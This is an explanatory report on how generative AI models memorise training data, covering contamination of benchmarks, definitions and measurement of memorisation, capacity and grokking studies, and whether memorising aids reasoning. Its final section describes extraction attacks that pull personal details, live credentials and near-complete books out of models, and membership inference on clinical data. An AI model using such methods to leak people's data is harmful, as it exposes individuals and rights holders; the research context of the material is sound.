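# Memorised training data and the question of whether generative AI models reason

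## What do "memorising" and "reasoning beyond the training data" mean?

A generative AI model has memorised a training example when its weights store information specific to that example, so that the example's presence in training shows in the model's behaviour. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. A model that has memorised a passage may output it word for word when a user supplies the opening lines, which matters if the passage is a private letter or a novel under copyright. If the model has memorised an exam question with its answer, a correct reply no longer shows that it can solve questions of that sort. Much of the argument over whether these models reason is about such exam questions.

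### How developers train and test a model

This report mainly concerns foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks. A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of one. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". During pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights slightly so that this token would get a higher probability next time. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.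 Many image generators learn a related task, restoring a picture from a noisy copy.

This procedure does not distinguish between learning a rule and storing an instance. A model can predict what follows "7 × 8 =" by storing "56" or by learning to multiply, and both work equally well on that line. The difference appears only on lines that were not in the data. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates this with a multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 and so has no entry for 13 × 12.

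Researchers therefore use a held-out test, in which they train the model on one part of the data and score it on the rest. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. A high score on the held-out part is evidence of generalisation, meaning good performance on cases that were not in the training data, because a table of stored answers would do no better than guessing on those cases.

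A benchmark is a test of this kind with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a scoring rule, used to compare models. For years, researchers tested methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until accuracy reached about 99.87%. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces how benchmarks, which began as an aid to funding decisions, became the field's dominant way of judging models. Benchmarks for language models range from school arithmetic to programming contests.

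This method works only if one party controls both the training set and the test set. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that the designer of an older evaluation generally fixed both sets together. Today a developer gathers the training set, often without releasing it, while someone else writes the test and often publishes it. The test can then leak into the training data in several ways. Web scrapers may collect it from a public repository. Its source material may already be public, as with the reading test SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia. Researchers may also enter the questions through the developer's own interface, and the developer may store them and later train on them. Of the 30 models surveyed in the paper, only 9 came with enough information for outsiders to judge the overlap.

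Disclosure has not obviously improved since. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100, the average fell from 58 to 40 in a year. Part of the drop may come from new indicators and newly included companies. But the project's site, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, shows that companies scored poorly on training data in all three years of the index.

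Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. Memorisation means that the model has retained them in its weights, which does not always follow. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted benchmark questions into the training text of a small language model, some of them 144 times. Soon afterwards, the model did better on those questions than on ones it had never seen. The advantage disappeared after the researchers trained it on fresh text, about 100 further tokens for each of the model's parameters. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that models forget contamination, though some effect may remain after intensive repetition. *Data Contamination* (2022) reports that even memorising test examples does not guarantee a better score on them. Contamination is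 therefore a reason to doubt a score, but it is not enough to establish how large the error is.

### Three definitions of memorisation

Researchers cannot simply read stored texts off the weights, so they infer memorisation from behaviour. The most direct way is extraction: getting the model to output a training example word for word or nearly so. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, cut a training sequence into a prefix $u$ and its true continuation $v$. They give $u$ to the model $f$ and take the most probable token at every step, a method called greedy decoding. The continuation is extractable if

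$$f(u) = v.$$

Suppose the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes the first four words with that number, the number is extractable. In the usual test, the prompt and the continuation are each 50 tokens long. Fifty tokens came to about 25 words in the data that Carlini and colleagues used, which is long enough that an exact match is seldom an accident.

However, models do occasionally complete text they were not trained on. The same researchers gave the prompts to GPT-2, which had been trained on a different collection, and it completed about 6% of them, against 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on the texts. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, collected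 sequences it could complete, deleted every exact copy of them from the data and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. When the researchers also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. The first retrained model had therefore completed most of these sequences because near-copies and fragments remained in the data, and a few because they were predictable enough to work out.

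Greedy decoding also misses some memorised text. Chatbots usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can give different replies. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows a case where the model ranked the true token first 36 times in a row, then second. Greedy decoding took the wrong token at that point and never got back to the text. Random drawing had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole continuation.

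This suggests a definition by degree. Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt produces the exact continuation. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each given everything before it:

$$p = P(v_1 \mid u) \times P(v_2 \mid u, v_1) \times \dots \times P(v_{50} \mid u, v_1, \dots, v_{49}).$$

The probability of generating a whole sequence falls quickly as the sequence gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, note that 50 tokens with a probability of 90% each have a combined probability of only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. They count a combined probability of 0.1% or more as extraction, and apply this threshold along the length of whole books.

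One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Reaching 95% would take 299 attempts. In the 16.2% case, six attempts already give about 65%. These figures can be calculated without running the attempts, because one pass of the full text through the model yields all the token probabilities. Someone guarding a credit card number needs to know how many attempts an attacker can make.

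Neither version of extraction separates a text that the model stored from one that any competent model would guess. Counterfactual memorisation does, and Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) define it in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* by comparing models that trained on an example $x$ with models that did not:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[M(x) \mid x \text{ in training}] - \mathbb{E}[M(x) \mid x \text{ not in training}].$$

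Here $M(x)$ is performance on $x$, such as the share of its tokens that the model predicts correctly, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many training runs. If models trained on the text predict 90% of its tokens correctly and models trained without it predict 25%, the score is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65.

To estimate it, the researchers trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. A news release in capital letters scored 0.65, and a report on a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28. A stock-options notice scored only 0.04 because it was one of many that differed only in the company and the figures, so a model could complete it from the others. The hardest texts also scored low, but that was because even the models trained on them failed to learn them.

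Computing the counterfactual score for a leading model is infeasible because it would mean training hundreds of copies. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a substitute that needs much less computation, the ratio $P(v \mid u)/P(v)$. Here $P(v \mid u)$ is the probability of continuation $v$ after prefix $u$, and $P(v)$ is its average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. "John Doe" is a likely continuation of "The murder was committed by", but it is also likely after many other prefixes, so the ratio is low. With the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that an extraction test would label memorised failed this stricter test. The ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with the counterfactual score, though only across 50 examples and in a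 small model. These results give reason to suspect that extraction tests overcount memorised sequences, but they are too limited to correct the counts precisely.

Which definition of memorising matters depends on the concern. If the concern is privacy, a leaked phone number is a problem however the model came to produce it. For a test score, the counterfactual definition is the right one, because the concern is whether the model would have answered correctly if the question had never been in its training data.

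### From repeating a text to finding a new method

Memorising and reasoning are the ends of a scale with several steps between them. For example, if a gardener plants 100 rows of tulips, with one tulip in the first row, two in the second, and so on up to 100 in the last, there are 5,050 tulips in total. What a model must do to find that total depends on its training data.

| Step | In the training data | How the model reaches 5,050 |
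|---|---|---|
| Repeating a text | This question, word for word, with its answer | It outputs the stored answer |
| Recalling a reworded copy | A grocer stacks tins on 100 shelves, one on the first, two on the second, and so on, with the answer | It matches tulips to tins and outputs the stored answer |
| Filling in a known template | Many questions about rows of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to N, with the formula N(N + 1)/2 | It puts 100 in place of N |
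| Applying a learned procedure to a new case | A general method for sums that grow evenly (average the first and last terms, multiply by the number of terms), shown on wages and loans | It recognises such a sum in the flower bed and computes 50.5 × 100 |
| Finding a new method | Only addition, one number after another | It pairs the first row with the last, the second with the second to last, and gets 50 pairs of 101 |

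The pairing trick appears in a story about Gauss as a schoolboy. The story is widely repeated online, so no current model could show that it invented the trick by answering this question.

The boundaries between these steps are blurred. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) divides verbatim memorisation into reciting passages that were repeated often in training, reconstructing predictable boilerplate, and recollecting sequences that were rare in training. Reconstruction is template-filling that happens to produce an exact copy. The mechanisms can also overlap. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that the parts of a language model that encoded a general rule appeared to be a subset of the parts it used to memorise mislabelled examples.

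The best direct evidence that models apply learned procedures comes from Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. For two Cohere models, they estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of a given reply. On factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. On simple mathematics, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line, the answer almost never appeared there, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents tended to show how to do that kind of problem, often in formulas or code, and the same document tended to influence replies to many problems of the same type. Looking up stored answers would not produce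 this pattern, but the tasks were easy ones that the models already did reliably, and the sample was a small part of the pretraining data.

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests the upper end of the scale with pairs of training and test problems in mathematics. Some pairs extend one method to a larger case, such as counting the rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after training on an eight-sided one. Others require combining two skills learned separately, such as using common divisors of whole numbers and factorising polynomials to find a common divisor of polynomials. The most demanding pairs require a change of approach, such as counting everything and subtracting the invalid cases after training on counting case by case. Fine-tuning models of the Qwen family brought clear gains on larger cases, limited gains on combinations and almost none on changes of approach. These results are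 for models from mid-2025, but they show that training at one level of the scale does not necessarily enable a model to succeed at the next.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses a similar gradation, ordering chess positions from common ones, which a model could play from memory, to entirely novel ones. It does this without access to any model's training data. The rate of illegal moves rose sharply for every model in the study as positions became less familiar.

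### Which steps count as reasoning

Hardly anyone would call repeating a text, or recalling a reworded copy, reasoning. People mostly disagree about whether using templates and learned procedures counts. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". Kambhampati's group had given GPT-4 planning puzzles about stacking blocks, and it solved about 30% of them. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, its performance collapsed, while ordinary planning programs had no difficulty. This suggests that GPT-4 relied on a template tied to familiar words for this task. But even a procedure that worked with unfamiliar words would not be enough for Kambhampati, who counts a shortcut as reasoning only if the system can establish from first principles that the shortcut is correct.

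Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, reaches a similar conclusion by examining definitions of reasoning, most of which define it as thinking about something logically and systematically. A logical system would give the same answer to two logically equivalent wordings, but nothing in next-token training enforces that. Højer prefers the term "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes the typical failure, in which a model solves an arithmetic word problem in one phrasing but struggles with it in another. This suggests that the model learned the template of the question rather than the arithmetic.

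When a model's answer changes because a question is reworded, that is evidence against reasoning. The argument that a model doesn't reason because its training doesn't guarantee consistent answers is weaker. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman found that people also choose differently when the same options are worded differently, and nobody concludes from this that people never reason. How consistent a given model's answers are under rewording has to be measured, because the form of the training objective doesn't determine it.

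The narrower term "reasoning beyond the training data" means reaching a correct answer by steps that apply to the case, when neither that answer nor a close variant of it was in the training data. Applying a learned procedure to a new case qualifies, and so does finding a new method. Filling in a known template does not, because the earlier fillings are close variants of the new one. Using this term avoids part of the dispute. People will still disagree about which variants count as close, but that disagreement is about the training data.

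The answer alone cannot show which step produced it, since every row of the table gives 5,050. Philosophers discussed this problem before language models existed. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine with a prepared reply to everything an interrogator might say. It would converse like an adult but, by general consent, would not be intelligent. Millière and Buckner treat the idea that language models are like this machine as the hypothesis to refute. They argue that language models are more than this because they can blend patterns from their data into new outputs, but that a model which only reproduced its data would deserve no more credit than a student who had found the answer key. Kambhampati gives the example of the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" The first candidate to hear it had to think, but one who answers well today has probably read a book of interview questions.

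An examiner therefore needs to see the training data or change the question so that the memorised answer is wrong. If the gardener starts with three tulips in the first row and still adds one per row, the total becomes 5,250. A model that still answers 5,050 was probably retrieving the memorised answer, while one that answers 5,250 may have worked it out, unless the training data included that version too.

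## Why do models memorise, and does it hinder or help general learning?

Each time a model trains on a passage during pretraining, it adjusts its weights to make the passage's tokens slightly more probable, but training on later text changes many of the same weights and partly undoes the adjustment. The model memorises the passage if these adjustments build up faster than they fade, which is most likely when the passage recurs often and the model is large. Some passages also have to be memorised because nothing else in the data would help the model predict them.

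Memorisation may replace learning, so that a model that can store the answers never finds the rule behind them. Or it may supply the facts and procedures that the model reasons with.

### Repetition, model size and prompt length

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues measured how three factors affect extraction. They used GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on an 825-gigabyte text collection called the Pile. For each of several lengths, they picked about 50,000 passages, deliberately including many that appear hundreds of times in the Pile. They counted how often a model completed a passage exactly.

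All three relations were log-linear: multiplying the cause by a fixed factor added a fixed amount to the share of passages extracted. For model size $N$ this means

$$\text{share extracted} \approx a + b \log_{10} N,$$

with $b$ equal to 19 percentage points. A model ten times as large therefore gave up another 19% of the passages. GPT-2 models, which had not trained on the Pile, showed no such growth with size, so better guessing can't explain it.

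Repetition had a similar effect. The models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times, but the version with 2.7 billion parameters completed 53.6% of those that occurred 100 times, given 150 tokens of context. The third influence, prompt length, affects how much a model reproduces, not how much it has stored. The largest model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt, because a longer prompt narrows down which passage should follow. An extraction test with short prompts will therefore miss some of what a model has memorised.

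These shares are high because the sample contained a lot of repeated text. In a random sample, the largest model completed about 7% of 1,000-token passages and the smallest about 4%. GPT-2 completed 2%.

These relations were less consistent in other model families. T5 models, which learn by filling gaps in a text, memorised about a tenth as much as GPT-Neo models of similar size. They also memorised passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196, apparently because many passages in the first group were mostly blank space. Removing duplicates from the training data cut extraction from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies, but it did not help with passages repeated more than about 100 times. Deduplication on this scale is imperfect and probably missed some copies. The largest OPT model tested, with 66 billion parameters, memorised a smaller share of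 the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. It had trained on a deduplicated collection that overlapped with the Pile.

Newer work also finds that larger models tend to memorise more. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) finds that memorisation rises nearly log-linearly with size within families of open models, but the rate differs widely between families, and more capable models do not always memorise more. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) finds less word-for-word recall in models with 1 billion parameters than in models with 3 billion. Recall was also much stronger when the prompt came from the start of a repeated excerpt than when it came from a random point inside it. The 2022 formula gives no usable estimate for a frontier model, because the developer usually discloses neither the model's size nor how thoroughly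 its data were deduplicated.

### Why an accurate learner has to memorise rare cases

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that models would memorise even if their training data were perfectly clean and free of repetition, because the most accurate learner has to memorise some examples that occur only once.

Suppose a program learns to label photographs, and its training set of $n$ pictures includes only one of a particular bird species. The species may make up about one in $n$ of all photographs, in which case it will probably appear again, or it may be so rare that it never does. One photograph is not enough to tell these cases apart. Memorising the label does almost no harm if the species never reappears, but failing to memorise it leads to errors on later photographs if the species does, so the best policy is to memorise the label in either case. The same reasoning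 applies to a mislabelled picture if the label given is still the most likely one.

Feldman's definition of memorisation is the counterfactual one, applied to labels. For a learning algorithm $A$, the main theorem gives the price of not fitting the one-off examples:

$$\text{error}(A) \geq \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of one-off examples that } A \text{ gets wrong}).$$

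The factor $\tau_1$ depends only on how common the different kinds of example are. If $\alpha$ is the frequency of a kind, then

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

which is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once in $n$ draws. It is large enough to matter when the data have a "long tail", meaning many kinds that are each rare but together make up a good part of the whole. Image and text collections usually do.

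Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, with the second most common kind half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are the only one of their kind. Each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its error on new data. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guessed on these examples would get about 7,650 wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points. The lowest possible error is about 15%, so not memorising these examples raises it by almost half.

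Some experimental results also suggest that memorisation helps general learning. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can affect a model, which prevents the model from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites a comparison in which models trained this way reached 98% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST, compared with 99.2% without the limit. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 82.7% and 92.8%. But private training also adds random noise, which could explain part of the difference.

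The theorem assumes that a learner cannot work out the rare label from the rest of the data. That is reasonable for the capital of a small country, but not for 5 + 7, which follows from a rule that other sums illustrate. The theorem also concerns only labels, and a model could store a fact from a web page without storing the page's wording. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a later information-theoretic result in which memorising one-off examples is also necessary, though it is unclear, according to the survey, how far such settings resemble typical datasets. It adds that memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong. Feldman's argument gives a reason to expect that developers of frontier models cannot remove all memorisation without losing accuracy on rare facts, but it doesn't justify storing test questions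 or private letters word for word.

### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage capacity by training models on random tokens. Random data contain no rule to learn, so any success at predicting them must come from memory. Each token was drawn with equal probability from 2,048 options and so carried $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits of information, or 704 bits for a sequence of 64 tokens. They increased the number of sequences until the total information a model stored stopped rising.

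The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. One with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 of these sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra room went unused.

Other methods give similar figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates about 2 bits per parameter for facts that a model has seen 1,000 times each. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits. It also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

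Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 2.88 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits},$$

or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread over the whole corpus, this comes to about 0.002 bits per token. A general grasp of language makes most tokens fairly predictable, so storing a passage exactly requires only the part that remains unpredictable. Suppose, for illustration, that this is 3 bits per token. The model could then store at most 9.6 billion tokens, or 0.06% of its corpus, and would have no room left for anything else. A passage with many copies takes up space only once, so the share could be somewhat higher. Even so, the model cannot be a copy of its training data, and its ability to continue ordinary text must come mostly from patterns that many texts share.

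The model still has ample room to store every well-known benchmark. At this rate, a test of 1,000 questions, with 100 tokens each, would take about 300,000 bits, or a thousandth of one per cent of the model's capacity. Whether a model has stored a particular benchmark depends on how often the benchmark appeared in the training data and how well the model retained it.

Morris and colleagues also trained small models on real web text after carefully removing duplicates. As the dataset grew towards a model's capacity, the model's predictions on new text got worse. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, the predictions improved quickly, a pattern known as double descent. One possible explanation is that a model with no room to store examples separately can only reduce its error further by using what the examples have in common. With the largest datasets, the models completed training passages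 no more often than passages they had never seen, so the completions came from generalisation.

The capacity figure comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, and applying it to a frontier model means extrapolating by a factor of thousands or more. The finding about completions applies to passages that occur only once, so it doesn't cover widely copied exam questions.

### Grokking, and image models that copy late

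A network can also move from memorising to generalising without running out of room. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic puzzles and found that some fitted the training examples almost perfectly, did badly on new ones for a long time, and then began to get the new ones right. They called this grokking.

The usual puzzle is arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. With the prime number 7, for instance, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. With the prime 97 there are 9,312 such divisions, and the network trains on half of them. Song and Ye (2026) recount in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* that Nanda and colleagues later looked inside a network that had learned clock-style addition and found that the general mechanism had been forming before the test score improved. A common explanation is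 that a network can memorise quickly, but a general solution works with smaller weights, so weight decay, a standard part of training that keeps shrinking the weights, gradually favours the general solution.

To predict which sizes of network would memorise first, Song and Ye timed how long each size took to memorise an equal amount of random answers and how long it took to get unseen divisions right. The smallest networks learned neither the training examples nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones generalised at once, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. Networks began to grok consistently at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising, although the actual threshold was typically about 32% lower than predicted. With the primes 193, 197 and 199, which produce larger datasets, no size of network grokked consistently.

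So a network with room to memorise will not necessarily memorise first. The outcome also depends on which solution training reaches sooner, and more data can favour the general one. The networks in these experiments were very small and trained many times on a tidy puzzle, whereas a frontier model trains on most of its text only a few times and few of its tasks follow one exact rule. Grokking shows that a network can still learn the rule after memorising the answers, but it doesn't let us predict when a large language model would do so.

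Image generators can go through the stages in the opposite order. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained diffusion models, which learn to restore pictures from noise, on small grey photographs of celebrities' faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training picture as from the second nearest. With a network of 4 million parameters, the faces reached good quality after about 100,000 training steps, however many pictures there were. Copying began only later, after roughly

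$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \approx 300\,n$$

steps, where $n$ is the number of training pictures. With 1,024 pictures that is about 300,000 steps, and with 32,768 it is nearly 10 million. Anyone who stops training between the two points gets new faces of good quality.

A larger dataset delayed copying even when the network had seen every picture equally often. The researchers' explanation is that networks quickly learn a smooth approximation to the data, which produces new faces, but are slow to learn the fine, irregular detail needed to reproduce individual pictures. Wider networks learned both sooner. Commercial image generators are far larger and train on captioned pictures, some of them duplicated, and other researchers have extracted training images from these generators. The study therefore explains why a diffusion model can avoid copying most of its data, but it doesn't establish that any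 particular picture won't be copied.

### Does storing facts crowd out rules?

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, offer the most direct evidence that memorising hinders learning. They trained four small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on 196 of the 200 possible addition and subtraction problems with single digits. They held out the four that combine 5 and 7 (5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5). The smallest model, with about 1,460 parameters, solved all four. The other three, which ranged from about 5,000 to 10.6 million parameters, solved none of them, although they got everything else right. Training the largest model for 1.5 million steps produced no grokking.

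The results were reversed on a list of 50 countries and their capitals, where the smallest model recalled 8.2% of the capitals and the others recalled all of them. When Barron and White trained each model on the sums and capitals together, none solved the held-out sums, and the smallest did badly at everything. They conclude that a small model has to learn the structure of the data because it cannot store it all, while a large model memorises the data instead.

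This is a lot to conclude from four sums involving a single pair of digits. Each model's reported result was also its best from any point in training, and the score used to choose it included the held-out sums. This favours a model that solves them only occasionally. The smallest model had not learned to add. On problems with numbers up to 19, it got 0% of the additions and 4.75% of the subtractions right. The experiment shows that a network can settle permanently on stored answers when it goes over a tiny dataset thousands of times, which is very different from pretraining a frontier model on trillions of varied tokens.

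An experiment closer to real pretraining gave the opposite result. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with examples of two invented tasks. Both tasks used pairs drawn from 100 arbitrary tokens. In one, the model had to compare the two tokens according to a hidden ranking, and in the other it had to add them by clock arithmetic. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs in each task never appeared in training. The larger models learned the tasks from rarer examples than the smaller ones, and they also answered the unseen pairs correctly. In the addition task, only larger models that saw frequent examples grokked.

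The researchers traced this to forgetting. In a small model, ordinary text kept changing the weights that the rare task had just adjusted, so the model had to start almost from scratch with each new example. In a model with a billion parameters, the two kinds of update hardly interfered with each other, so the model retained what it had learned from one example until the next. The models also learned less from a hundred examples in every hundredth batch of training text than from one example in every batch, although the total was the same.

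On this account, retaining examples lets a model find the rule that connects them. Barron and White's result does not contradict this, because their larger models had no competing text and no further examples from which to learn a rule. Huang and colleagues' setting is the better guide to large-scale pretraining, but their tasks were artificial, their largest model was small by 2026 standards, and they did not include post-training.

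### Evidence from inside larger models

Ruis and colleagues estimated how much individual training documents influenced the two Cohere models' answers. They used influence functions, a method that avoids retraining the models without each document. Relative to how much information the answer contained, individual documents had less influence on worked mathematical answers than on factual ones, and the difference was greater in the larger model, which had 35 billion parameters. Documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with much programming material, were about ten times as common among the most influential documents for mathematics as expected by chance.

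Both results fit the earlier finding that, when calculating, the models drew on demonstrations of a method. The sample of 2.5 billion tokens could have missed rare documents that supplied the answers, though Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple mathematics. They also analysed only pretraining, so their work cannot show how much of a current reasoning model's ability comes from the worked solutions and reinforcement learning used in post-training.

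Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate memory from general ability by removing parts of a model. Their method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction. Averaged over a large sample of texts, curvature is high in directions that many texts depend on and almost zero in a direction that matters for only one memorised passage, though it may be high for that passage alone.

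The researchers split each weight matrix $W$ into components:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top.$$

Each $v_j$ is a pattern in the signals entering the matrix, each $u_i$ is a pattern in the error signals coming back to it, and $C_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between them. The average curvature of a component is approximately $\lambda_i \mu_j$, where $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ measure how strongly $u_i$ and $v_j$ occur. In three late layers of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. They then retested the model.

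| Task | Score after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The model lost most of its ability to recite but kept nearly all of its logical reasoning, so the two do not depend equally on the same components. It retained common facts best. Its accuracy on the largest city of a country hardly changed, while its accuracy on the chief executive of a company fell by 78%. This is the pattern to expect from Feldman's argument, since a rare fact has little in common with the rest of the data and has to be stored separately.

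The drop in mathematics is harder to interpret. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model followed the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but added these up to 220 instead of 260. Either the model had memorised such sums, or it calculated them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their results. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so it did not remove memory alone. It is unknown whether a far larger model, trained much more heavily on mathematics, would lose the same abilities.

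The researchers applied the same method to an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. The edit reduced its recall of the false labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, and its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67% to 71.7%. Memorisation had hindered the classifier's general learning, as the 2025 survey notes it can when labels are wrong.

Memorisation is a poor substitute for learning when a model stores falsehoods, or when it stores the answers to a small set of problems without finding their common rule. But memorisation can also help general learning. In the sheep problem, a model with a sound method still needs the result of 20 + 80 + 160, from memory or from some specialised mechanism. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument by proposing that a model which has memorised rare examples can combine their features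 in cases it has not seen. For large models trained on varied text, the evidence favours the view that memorisation contributes to their general ability. It is a much weaker guide to how a model produced any single answer, because a model that has learned a general method can also have stored the solution to a widely copied test question, and may use either.

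## What security, privacy and copyright risks does memorised data create?

A model that has memorised a popular exam question may also have memorised a stranger's phone number, a working password or most of a novel. This does harm if someone who shouldn't have the text can extract it, which depends heavily on their access to the model. Users of a commercial chatbot can only send requests and read replies, and the developer may screen both. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, calculate the probability the model assigns to a given passage and remove any screening.

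### Personal details and passwords

Personal details reach a model mostly through web pages. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that an ordinary user could make ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, output parts of its training data word for word. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses. The attacker could not choose which data came out, so the method did not work for looking up a particular person. Someone who already knows the text around a detail can target that detail more effectively.

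The people exposed may never have used the model, and they have no easy way of finding out that it stored their details. Many of these details were already public, which limits the extra harm. But even if a website takes down a page at someone's request, a model trained on that page may keep what it stored for as long as people use it. The presence of a record in the training data can also be sensitive in itself. If a model trained on a clinic's files, an attacker can use a technique called membership inference to establish that a certain person's file was among them, and so learn that the person was a patient.

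Passwords and access keys get into training data because programmers leave them in code they publish. *Do Not Give Away My Secrets* (2023) describes a test of commercial coding assistants that recovered credentials from public code, including two that were still valid. An intruder can use a valid key immediately, at the account owner's expense. This is also the easiest leak to repair, because the memorised copy is useless once the owner cancels the key.

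### Whole books

In copyright lawsuits, authors have called language models giant copying machines, and developers have replied that the models contain only statistical correlations. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested both descriptions on 14 open-weight models, using 200 books from Books3, a file-shared collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several of the models had been trained on. They picked 100 of the books at random and chose the rest to include bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

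The researchers repeated the usual 50-token extraction test every ten characters through each book. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extractable continuation, again using the 0.1% threshold for extractability.

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. However, Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had memorised almost all of Orwell's *1984*, and its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, coverage stayed below about 0.4% in the models compared. The average extraction rate for Llama 3.1 70B across random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%, which hides these differences between books.

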